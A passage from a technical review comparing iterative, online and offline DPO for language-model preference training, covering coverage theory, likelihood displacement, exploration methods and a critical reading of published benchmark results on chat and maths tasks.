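| None | 31.97% | 31.37% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.26% | 41.18% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.83% | 37.64% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.16% | 40.99% |
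| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.44% | 43.54% |

On-policy DPO scored about 4 points higher than offline DPO after length correction and 2 points higher without it. Offline DPO did slightly better on two other benchmarks, scoring 57.2% against 55.5% on TruthfulQA and 65.6% against 64.5% on ARC, a set of science questions.

The results agree with the theory but don't isolate the mechanism. In the summarisation experiment, the on-policy run received new labels in every round while the offline run reused the first round's labels, so the on-policy run ended with five times as many. The chat comparison probably has a similar imbalance, with three times as many. More labels would reduce the error even if coverage never improved. Win rates over three or five rounds also don't measure how fast the policy approaches its target.

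### What the theorem assumes

The most obvious simplification is that the features are fixed. In a real network they change during training, and a step that improves one response can damage another in ways a linear model rules out. Kim and colleagues say a similar result holds for more general classes of policy, with coverage redefined to match. That result still requires the class to contain the best policy and preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

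A more serious restriction is that the guarantee applies only if each batch contains more than roughly $C$ pairs, multiplied by factors such as the number of features. With smaller batches, the first update may not bring the policy closer to the target, and the improvement may never start. Since $C$ can grow exponentially with $R$, the first batch might have to be impossibly large when the starting policy almost never writes good responses. Developers don't know $C$ for a language model, so they can't check whether their batches are large enough.

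The theorem also assumes that the labeller's choices follow the true preferences. If they follow different preferences, the policy converges to those instead. The theorem therefore doesn't cover fresh responses labelled by a reward model trained on the original labels. The offline lower bound still applies in that case, because it holds for anything a learner can do with the original labels.

But recycled labels produced most of the improvement in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, so coverage in this statistical sense can't be the only explanation. Tang and colleagues also found in 2024 that coverage alone did not explain the gap between online and offline training in their experiments, and theorists have proved that the two can be equivalent under idealised conditions.

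### Where the lost probability goes

Another explanation concerns how DPO changes the probabilities of responses during training. DPO can make the chosen response less likely as well as the rejected one, and Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, investigate where the lost probability goes. None of the responses they tracked, including variations on the chosen and rejected ones, became more likely during DPO.

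A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. A training step of size $\eta$ that penalises a single token with probability $p$ lowers that token's score by $\eta(1-p)$ and raises every other token's score by $\eta$ times that other token's own probability. The most likely of these other tokens gets the largest increase, and the rest can lose probability even though their scores have risen.

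The example below has four tokens and a step size of one.

| Token | Before | After a push against D | After a push against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68.3% | 80.9% |
| B | 30% | 25.3% | 11.0% |
| C | 9% | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Pushing against the unlikely token D moves 8.3 points to A, but only 0.8 come from D. The rest come from B and C, which the push did not target. Pushing against B moves 20.9 points to A, and 19.0 come from B. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It takes the most probability from untargeted text when the rejected text was already unlikely, which is typical of off-policy pairs. A response just sampled from the policy is more likely to have a fairly high probability under it.

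Full DPO also pushes towards the chosen response. When the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the two pushes are equally strong and their side effects on the other tokens' scores cancel. Once the responses diverge, the pushes act after different text, so these side effects may not cancel. Ren and Sutherland therefore prove the effect only for a push against one label in a simple classifier, and say that real responses behave in more complicated ways. Later work supports the general picture. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2025), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, study the same fall, which they call likelihood displacement, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces it to the push against rejected responses.

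The probability that DPO removes from a response moves to whatever was already most likely under the policy, which may not resemble the chosen response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after preference training. A fixed dataset gives no feedback on such text unless one of its pairs contains it. On-policy sampling brings the text into the next batch, where the labeller can rank it last. Fresh samples can therefore help even when the labels are recycled, as long as the labeller recognises the new kind of failure.

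Other methods can reduce squeezing without fresh sampling. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes one that makes the rejected responses more likely before DPO begins. The probability of other responses then falls more slowly, even though the pairs stay the same. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space* changes the optimiser instead. If these methods work well enough, they weaken this argument for regenerating pairs.

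A fall in the probability of chosen responses isn't always a bad sign. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features and drew the training pairs from only 50 of them, leaving out the best response. DPO lowered the average probability of the chosen responses but raised the probability of the best response. In a second simulation, with 500 responses that shared no features, DPO also moved probability to unseen responses, but it had no basis for favouring the good ones. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) also suggests that lowering the probability of rejected responses may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning. Whether the lost probability moves to good responses depends on how well the network generalises, and sampling from the policy is a direct way to check.

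### Deliberate exploration

Resampling can't teach the policy about a response it never writes. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, quantify this in a problem with only two responses. If the starting policy gives the better one a small enough probability, online DPO can remain well short of the best policy for about $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds of one pair each. That is 6 rounds at a beta of 0.05 but about 134,000 at 0.01, so this limit matters mainly when the developer wants the policy to move far from its starting point. It also applies to iterative and offline DPO.

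XPO changes online DPO in two ways. It draws one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference model. It also adds a term to the loss that lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, which encourages the policy to try other responses. In theory, the number of pairs needed depends on the coverage of the best possible set of responses rather than the coverage of the starting model. In the two-response problem, a set with equal numbers of each response would have a coverage constant of at most 2, however rarely the starting model writes the better one.

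XPO's practical gain is less certain. After three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, XPO scored 29.35% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.33% and 24.9% for iterative DPO. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can shift win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than either difference. An earlier model was trained with iterative DPO on the best and worst of eight responses instead of two. It scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval but only 23.1% on Arena-Hard, so sampling more responses may achieve some of the same benefit.

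Exploration bonuses also may not work as intended. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) examines two related methods that add a bonus when fitting the reward, and proves that under a KL penalty the bonus fails to move sampling towards responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reference model already produces, where exploration is least needed.

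## Where have published results shown gains?

Most published comparisons favour iterative DPO. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a dozen papers for the statement that iterative versions of DPO and similar methods significantly outperform offline ones. But studies of iterative DPO use very different baselines, and their results support three claims that are easy to confuse.

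One claim is that later rounds beat earlier ones. This is weak evidence that iterative training beats offline DPO, because by round three a policy has had more updates, and usually more labels, than it had in round one.

Another claim is that iterative DPO beats a matched offline run, which uses the same prompts and labeller but samples its pairs only once, from the starting model. If both runs also use the same constraint and the same number of labels and updates, any difference must come from refreshing the pairs.

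Many papers show that iterative DPO beats offline DPO trained on an outside dataset, in which other models wrote the responses and other labellers often ranked them. This comparison helps a developer decide whether to download a public dataset or run iterative DPO. But the gain may not come from refreshing the preference pairs, because the labels and the source of the responses also differ.

### Summaries and dialogue

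Some of the clearest results from human raters come from *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which used online DPO to train PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the Google models in the study. At every update, the policy wrote two responses to each of 128 prompts, and the much larger PaLM 2-L picked the better response in each pair. The offline baseline used the same starting model and prompts but trained on existing pairs labelled by people.

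Human raters then compared the two models on Reddit summaries and two kinds of dialogue, and scored each response from 1 to 5.

| Task | Preferred online DPO | Tie | Preferred offline DPO | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpful dialogue | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmless dialogue | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

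Online training had a similar advantage on summaries with two other loss functions. Raters preferred it 64.8% of the time with IPO and 71.4% with SLiC. The benefit therefore isn't specific to the DPO loss.

Offline DPO also overfitted. Its win rate on summaries, as judged by Google's Gemini Pro, dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO kept improving and took the lead after about 4,000. For the human evaluation, Guo and colleagues picked the best version of each model, so the gap in the table is not just a result of training the offline model for too long. But PaLM 2-L had labelled about 512,000 fresh pairs by update 4,000, which would be a very large number for human labellers.

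Longer answers explain part of the advantage. Online DPO produced longer responses, though raters still gave it higher scores when Guo and colleagues compared summaries of similar length. They also trained two dialogue models with shorter answers, telling the labeller to prefer short answers for one and very short answers for the other. Average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90 and 40, and the quality score fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26. The 90-token model still scored above offline DPO's 3.44, but the 40-token model did not.

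The labeller's size mattered even more. The next table shows how often Gemini Pro preferred the online model's summaries when labellers of different sizes ranked the training pairs.

| Labeller for online DPO | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS, same size as the policy | 82.3% | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% |

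When the labeller was no larger than the policy, online DPO on fresh responses improved on its starting point but did worse on this task than offline training on human labels. Human raters saw a much smaller difference, scoring the two at 3.41 and 3.46.

When Guo and colleagues trained the larger PaLM 2-S on helpful dialogue, online DPO beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time with PaLM 2-XS as the labeller and 89.3% of the time with PaLM 2-L. In all of these experiments, the offline run used different responses and labels from the online run, so the results show a gain over training on an outside dataset, not over a matched offline run.

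### Chat assistants

The best-known chat result has a similar limitation. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B themselves and then ran three rounds of DPO with 20,000 new prompts in each. They labelled the pairs with a reward model they had trained on about 850,000 pairs from public datasets. In every round, they used the starting model as the reference and trained on all the pairs collected so far.

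The offline baseline trained for one pass on Nectar, a public dataset of other models' answers ranked by GPT-4. The runs therefore differed in their prompts, the source of the responses, the ranker and the length of training. They shared a batch size and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is consistent with the advice in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO needs surprisingly low learning rates.

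Dong and colleagues also repeated the iterative run with a penalty on long answers, and again with UltraRM-13B as the labeller.

| Training | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| Offline DPO on Nectar | 22.5% | 22.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty | 38.1% | 22.1% |
| Iterative DPO labelled by UltraRM-13B | 20.7% | 24.3% |

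The main iterative run beat offline DPO by 8.8 points on AlpacaEval and 6.7 on Arena-Hard. Both leads are larger than the 3 to 4 points that Xie, Foster and colleagues attribute to a change of random seed. But changing the labeller had about as large an effect. With UltraRM, iterative DPO scored below offline DPO on AlpacaEval, and with the length penalty it scored slightly below offline DPO on Arena-Hard. Only one of the three iterative runs clearly beat offline DPO on both tests.

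Dong and colleagues call style a key reason for the iterative model's higher win rates. They found that its answers were more detailed and used more lists and bold text. The length penalty made answers 42% shorter, which raised the model's score on the test that corrects for length and lowered it on the one that doesn't.

Tests of knowledge and reasoning showed much smaller differences. The iterative model scored 0.5 to 1.2 points higher than the offline one on GSM8K (grade-school maths), MMLU (general knowledge) and two coding tests. It scored 1.4 points lower on TruthfulQA and 0.9 lower on ARC. Kim and colleagues' more recent on-policy model also scored slightly lower than offline DPO on both, so the advantage in conversation may not extend to those tests.

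A fairer baseline would probably have scored higher than the one trained on Nectar. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports that DPO improves when developers reduce the mismatch between the model's outputs and the preference dataset. They can do this without further rounds by sampling pairs once from the starting model.

Few chat studies include a baseline of that kind, and those that come close don't control for some other factor. *AIPO* (2024) kept the total training data constant and varied how much of it went into each round. Splitting the data into rounds improved performance, and the later experiments used 20,000 pairs per round. But each round also replaced the reference model, so some of the gain may have come from a looser constraint on the policy. The answers also grew longer over the rounds.

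Kim et al. and Xiong et al. both kept the reference model fixed and found that iterative DPO beat offline DPO. But Kim et al. probably gave the iterative run more labels, and Xiong et al. evaluated mainly with the reward model that had supplied the labels.

None of these chat comparisons is decisive alone, but they have different weaknesses and iterative DPO won each of them, so a single flaw is less likely to explain all the gains.

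### Reasoning with checkable answers

Maths is a cleaner test because an answer checker doesn't reward length or formatting. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, a 2023 model that is weaker at maths than today's models. The policy wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. Pang and colleagues then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, using up to ten pairs per problem, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round.

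They returned to the same problems every time and replaced the reference with the latest policy. They also changed the loss for each pair to

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|},$$

where $|y_c|$ is the length of the chosen response and $\alpha$ was 1. The added term is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning. It pushes up the probability of the chosen response directly.

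The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, on the harder competition problems in MATH, and on the science questions in ARC-Challenge. Each test had its own training run.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard DPO, one round | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Modified DPO, round 1 | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
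| Round 4 | 81.6% | not run | not run |

On GSM8K, the final model beat standard DPO by 19.8 points, but most of that gain came from the modified loss rather than iteration. One round of training with the modified loss on the same pairs beat DPO by 11.3 points, and the next three rounds added 8.5. On MATH, the first round accounted for 5.3 points of the 8.4-point gain.

The added term probably helped because standard DPO made correct solutions less likely during training on GSM8K, while they became more likely when Pang and colleagues included the term. Fine-tuning on correct solutions before running standard DPO gave only 60.3% accuracy.

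The improvement also shrank quickly. Successive rounds added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points on GSM8K, and 7.0, 1.4 and 0.5 on ARC-Challenge. The last ARC-Challenge gain is about six of the 1,172 science questions, so it could easily be chance. Pang and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of problems limits what the model can learn from further rounds.

On ARC-Challenge, the number of preference pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the policy no longer gave any wrong answers to many questions. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature in the later rounds to get more incorrect solutions. The gains in those rounds therefore came from a change in sampling as well as from a newer policy.

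"Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization" tests whether more data alone could explain its improvement on GSM8K by running a single round with twice as many preference pairs. Doubling the pairs raised single-round accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two normal rounds. This suggests that extra pairs explain about a third of the second round's gain, and that the other 3.2 points have a different cause.

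This is better evidence for refreshing than most chat studies offer, but the comparison is still not fully matched. Pang and colleagues got the extra pairs by drawing more pairs per problem, apparently from the same 30 solutions. The second normal round provided 30 new solutions with new correctness labels and reset the reference. The number of updates may also have differed. They limited each round to 5,000 updates of 16 pairs, or 80,000 pairs. The control could not have made a full pass over its 110,000 to 120,000 pairs if the same limit applied to it.

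*Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline versions of one method. The method builds preference pairs from single steps of a solution instead of whole responses. The policy, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model, generated several next steps at each point. A search procedure estimated which were most promising by combining the correctness of the final answer with the policy's own assessment. The best and worst steps at each point became a pair.

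The method raised accuracy from 75.9% to 81.8% on GSM8K, from 28.9% to 34.7% on MATH and from 60.6% to 76.4% on ARC-Challenge. These gains are measured against the fine-tuned starting model, so they don't show that online training was necessary. On ARC-Challenge, the online version also achieved higher validation accuracy than its offline variant as training progressed. That comparison supports a gain from online training over a matched offline run, but only on one benchmark and with an unusual way of building preference pairs.

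Xie, Goyal and colleagues also prove that offline training can fail if the fixed data almost never contain a wrong answer that the policy has come to favour. Suppose the source of the data gives this answer at most 0.1% of the time, while the policy gives it at least 90% of the time. After 100 pairs, there is at least an 80% chance that some policy could fit every pair perfectly and still give the best answer no more than 10% of the time. Sampling from the latest policy avoids this, because the wrong answer soon appears in a pair. The proof assumes that training can reduce the loss to exactly zero, which doesn't happen in practice.

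By 2025, researchers were more likely to compare iterative DPO with reinforcement learning than with offline DPO. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ask whether DPO could replace reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute. They report that several rounds of DPO, with an answer checker as the labeller, matched the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning closely while using much less compute.

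If that result holds up, small laboratories have a good reason to try iterative DPO. But it doesn't show that the repeated rounds were needed, because a well-designed offline run might do just as well. Tu and colleagues also found that a single round of DPO significantly improved mathematical reasoning, so the later rounds would have to add enough to justify the extra training.

### What developers adopted

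Training recipes for released models show what developers found worth using but rarely include the comparison needed to measure the benefit. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training after the initial text-prediction stage. In each round, Meta collected new human preferences on responses from recent models, fine-tuned the policy on good examples, and ran DPO mainly on the newest pairs. Meta chose DPO over PPO because it needed less compute and produced models that followed instructions better. Meta also used the extra loss term from Pang and colleagues, with a smaller weight of 0.2.

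Meta didn't report an otherwise identical run with fixed preference pairs. Each round also added new fine-tuning data, so even an improvement from one round to the next may have come partly or entirely from that data.

In *Tülu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI ran a single round of DPO. Its fine-tuned model and a range of other models answered a set of prompts, and GPT-4o rated the answers to form preference pairs. Including the fine-tuned model's own answers improved the trained model's average score compared with leaving them out. This is evidence for training on a model's own answers, but not for refreshing the pairs, because the developers sampled them only once.

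For tasks with checkable answers, several prominent open recipes then used online reinforcement learning. *Tülu 3* already included such a stage after DPO, DeepSeek-R1 relied on GRPO in January 2025, and later that year Olmo 3 kept a DPO stage before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could provide fresh samples without running DPO in rounds.

*LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in small models, still describes iterative DPO as a way to improve reasoning, in which the current model may generate its pairs by interacting with a stronger teacher. If the teacher writes some of the responses, the pairs are no longer fully on-policy, and a gain could come from the teacher's knowledge instead of from refreshing the pairs.

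The table matches each main result to the claim it supports.

| Study | Labeller | Rounds | Compared with | Result | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | PaLM 2-L | New pairs at every update | Existing human-labelled pairs | Raters preferred online summaries 64% to 8% | Beats an outside set |
| Dong and colleagues | Reward model | 3 | DPO on Nectar | 31.3% against 22.5% on AlpacaEval | Beats an outside set |
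| *AIPO* | Not compared here | Varied | Same amount of data, split differently | Better scores but longer answers | Beats a matched offline run, except that the reference changed |
| Kim and colleagues | Reward model | 3 | Pairs sampled once from the starting model | 45.4% against 41.3% on AlpacaEval | Later rounds beat earlier ones; beats a matched offline run, except for the number of labels |
| Pang and colleagues | Answer checker | 4 | One round with twice as many pairs | 78.0% after two rounds against 74.8% on GSM8K | Later rounds beat earlier ones; partial support against a matched offline run |
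| Xie, Goyal and colleagues | Answer checker and the policy itself | Several | Offline variant of the same method | Higher validation accuracy on ARC-Challenge | Beats a matched offline run on one test |
| Tu and colleagues | Answer checker | Several | Reinforcement learning | Similar accuracy with less compute | None of the three directly |
| Llama 3 | People | 6 | No offline run | No measured difference | None of the three |
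| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 1 | Only other models' responses | Better average score | None of the three; supports using the policy's own text |

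## How often must the pairs be regenerated?

To test how often the pairs must be regenerated, researchers have to vary the synchronisation interval $s$, the number of updates between refreshes, while changing as little else as possible. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta ran the most direct test in 2025. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO at several values of $s$, both on maths problems with an answer checker and on ordinary user requests with a reward model. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the responses before training, so no run learned from another model's text. They also ran GRPO with new responses at every update.

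### Maths problems

The maths problems came from NuminaMath, a public collection. Removing proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems left about 261,000. Each update used a batch of 64. The table gives accuracy on three tests, averaged over 50 attempts.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
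| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on Math500 and online DPO gained 11.3, so pairs sampled once provided more than half of the improvement. Regenerating the pairs every 100 updates was enough to get the rest. The runs with regenerated pairs differ by less than two points on Math500 and follow no consistent order. The reported standard errors on Math500 are 1.1 to 1.6 points and reflect variation across repeated attempts at the test, not across repeated training runs.

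Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference model together with the generator in the semi-online and online runs, but kept it fixed in the offline run. Beta was 0.1 in every run. Resetting the reference loosens the constraint on the policy, so part of the five-point gap between offline and online DPO may come from the policy being able to move further.

A different experiment shows how much the reference model can matter. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, compared training Llama-3-8B-Instruct offline, on a fixed set of other models' responses, with training it online on the same prompts with the same reward model. Online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high on AlpacaEval 2. They then changed the offline method by regularly copying the policy into the reference model, one update behind, and limiting how far any single token's probability ratio could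 affect the loss. Together, these changes closed the gap without changing the training data.

Most of that improvement came from updating the reference model, but the limit on the ratios was also necessary. The result may not transfer directly to the maths runs, because Liu and colleagues started from other models' responses and found that the exact timing of the copy mattered. Still, it shows that updating the reference model can raise scores without new responses.

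Updating the reference model also made online training on maths less likely to collapse into very short answers. When Lanchantin and colleagues examined how this collapse begins, they found that early in training the policy's answers tended to be either very short or very long, and the short ones were correct more often. In unstable runs, the policy could exploit this by writing shorter and shorter answers, and its score on held-out problems fell. In stable runs, the answers gradually became longer.

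### Chat

The reference model stayed fixed in all the chat runs, so they don't have this complication. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and an outside reward model, Athene-RM-8B, ranked the responses. Two GPT-4 models judged the results.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
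| None | 27.3% | 32.0% | 21.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 38.2% |
| DPO, s = 10 | 81.6% | 61.1% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| DPO, s = 5 | 78.7% | 58.5% | 60.7% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1% | 62.8% | 60.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1% | 55.0% | 54.3% |

The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled. Two column headings in the paper's table appear to be swapped. The 21.3% listed as the starting model's AlpacaEval score under GPT-4o is its Arena-Hard score under GPT-4-1106. A later table gives the AlpacaEval score under GPT-4o as 32.0%, and the format of the error ranges is also consistent with a swap.

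Online DPO beat offline DPO on AlpacaEval by 29.9 points under one judge and 23.4 under the other, far more than a change of random seed would normally produce. Regenerating the pairs every 5 or 10 updates did almost as well as regenerating them at every update on most measures. But on Arena-Hard under GPT-4o, regenerating every 10 updates ($s = 10$) scored 7.4 points below online DPO and only 4.8 above offline DPO.

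These large gaps reflect both the freshness of the pairs and the number of different pairs each run could train on. Over 1,500 updates, the chat runs went through the same 1,000 prompts about 48 times, so the offline run could train on each of its pairs up to 48 times. In the other runs, the generator had changed by the time a prompt came up again, so they could train on up to 48,000 different pairs, each with its own label. A fairer offline run would have sampled 48 pairs per prompt from the starting model before training began.

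Lanchantin and colleagues' method for choosing the final models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They saved versions of each model during training and picked the one with the highest length-adjusted reward on about 470 held-out prompts. If the offline model peaked after a few passes and then overfitted, its score comes from a version near the peak. But that version still had thousands fewer responses and labels to learn from than the other runs did.

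The held-out rewards came from Athene-RM-8B, the same model that labelled the pairs, so this selection would not reveal whether a policy was exploiting that model's errors. The GPT-4 judges, which were not used in training, also preferred the refreshed models.

Repetition is a smaller concern on maths, where one pass over the problems would take about 4,000 updates. The main weakness of the maths comparison is therefore the reference model, whereas on chat it is the repeated pairs. Refreshing the pairs helped in both, which makes it less likely that either weakness explains the whole benefit. However, both comparisons used the same 8-billion-parameter starting model.

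### Why 100 updates worked on maths but not on chat

Lanchantin and colleagues also tried $s = 100$ on chat, but found it too unstable. There were so few prompts that the policy would have trained on each set of responses about three times before a refresh. The constraint was also much weaker, with beta at 0.01 compared with 0.1 on maths. To assign 90% probability to a preference, DPO therefore has to widen the log-probability gap between the two responses by about 220 relative to the reference model, compared with 22 on maths. The policy could move a long way from its old responses within 100 updates.

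The optimiser settings also differed. The researchers used Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. A small constant, epsilon, keeps the steps from getting too large when the gradients are close to zero. Epsilon was 10,000 times larger on maths than on chat, and the researchers found that raising it made sudden collapses less common. So the failure at $s = 100$ shows that one combination of settings was unstable, but not that chat always needs a refresh every 10 updates.

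### Side effects of refreshing

The policy's answers became less varied even with fresh pairs. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell sharply in all the refreshed maths runs, including GRPO. Low entropy makes responses to the same problem more alike, so more problems end in ties and give no pair.

Offline DPO showed no such fall in entropy, but Lanchantin and colleagues measured entropy on the training responses, which in the offline run all came from the starting model. The measurement may therefore have missed a loss of variety in the trained policy. The team tried rewarding higher entropy at several strengths but could not reliably keep entropy stable. Entropy fell less on chat tasks, perhaps because the reward model gives graded scores instead of only right or wrong.

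They also tested the extra loss term that raises the probability of the chosen response. This term produced most of the improvement over standard DPO in Pang and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, but it did not help in the online and semi-online maths runs. The chosen responses did not become much less likely in these runs, so the term had little to correct. Frequent refreshing may have removed the need for it, although the models and training settings also differed.

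Regenerating the pairs did not protect skills that the labeller did not assess. Online DPO on chat alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and maths gave 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge, slightly higher than the 62.8% on AlpacaEval from chat training alone.

### How stale can the responses be?

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, controlled the amount of data more carefully. They trained small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, generating $s$ batches at a time and making one update on each before generating more. They varied $s$ from 1 to 64. Every run made 256 updates on about 130,000 samples in total, so runs with a larger $s$ used older responses but the same number of them.

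A larger "gold" model provided the preferences used to train the reward model, and later scored the finished policies to show whether they were improving or only exploiting their reward model. The gold model did not label the new responses, so the labels in every round were recycled.

PPO performed worse as the responses got older, although $s = 1$ and $s = 2$ gave similar results. An appendix experiment by Tang and colleagues had also suggested that older data reduces performance. But when Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted win rate against distance from the starting model, PPO followed the same curve at every value of $s$. Older responses seemed to slow its progress along the curve without changing the trade-off between win rate and distance, so longer training might recover some of the lost performance.

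Online DPO tolerated old samples better than the other methods. PPO was best with completely fresh responses, but at $s = 64$ only DPO still learned a reasonable amount. Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried sampling two responses and fine-tuning on the better one, which uses as many samples as DPO but doesn't contrast them directly. That method lost much more performance, so they suggest DPO's robustness may come from the contrast. The shape of the loss could also contribute, because a pair has little further effect once the policy ranks it correctly by a wide margin.

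Larger policies were also more robust. For the 410-million-parameter model, the runs with $s = 16$ and $s = 32$ ended far from the best combination of win rate and KL divergence. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, even the worst setting, $s = 64$, came quite close to the best result. Making the reward model larger did not improve robustness.

With 256 updates, $s = 64$ means four rounds of generation, about as many as in typical iterative DPO, so this is some of the closest evidence on using a few large rounds. The experiment kept the reference model fixed and the number of samples equal, which avoids the two main complications in the Meta experiments. But summarising Reddit posts is a narrow task, and the policies were small even for 2024.

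A delay of only one update seems to barely affect performance. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B chat model on responses from one step earlier, which allowed generation and training to run at the same time. It won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, the same as the model trained on fresh responses. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% with delayed responses and 52.2% with fresh ones.

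The researchers also tried making two or three updates on each batch instead of generating more samples. The smaller models reached a higher win rate from the same number of samples but moved further from the starting model. Developers who accept that shift can therefore reuse pairs in place of generating some new ones.

An earlier study, *BPO* (2024), varied how often new data arrived under a fixed labelling budget. According to Lanchantin and colleagues, it found that semi-online DPO could beat fully online DPO if the reference model was updated more often. This also suggests that refresh frequency and the choice of reference model need separate tests.

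### Four rounds of reinforcement learning

Newer studies have tested GRPO with much older samples. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained five models on maths for 4,096 updates. Standard GRPO generated new responses every 4 updates. The alternative generated them in four batches and made 1,024 updates on each batch. Every run used the same total number of responses. The table shows average accuracy over five maths tests, with a modified version of GRPO in the last column.

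| Starting model | GRPO, s = 4 | GRPO, s = 1,024 | Modified GRPO, s = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |

Ordinary GRPO lost 4 to 9 points when it generated responses in four stages. The modified version recovered the loss on four of the five models and part of it on the fifth, Qwen3-Base-8B.

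The failure came from how GRPO handles old responses. It divides each token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that wrote it, and normally stops learning from a token once this ratio moves outside 0.8 to 1.2. After hundreds of updates, many tokens are outside that range, so the policy learns less from the old responses. Tian and colleagues widened the range to 0 to 5. Training then improved quickly at first but later collapsed.

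They traced the collapse to responses that had scored below their group's average. Repeated updates made a token in such a response extremely unlikely, but GRPO kept making large updates to the tokens after it, which the current policy would almost never reach. The modified method drops a below-average response from an update if any of its tokens has a ratio below 0.0001. This removed only 0.2% to 4% of tokens on average, so most of the old data was still usable.

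Tian and colleagues also varied the number of generation stages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the modified method and keeping the number of updates the same.

| Generation stages | Updates per stage | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 47.3% |
| 4 | 1,024 | 48.0% |
| 2 | 2,048 | 46.1% |
| 1 | 4,096 | 45.7% |

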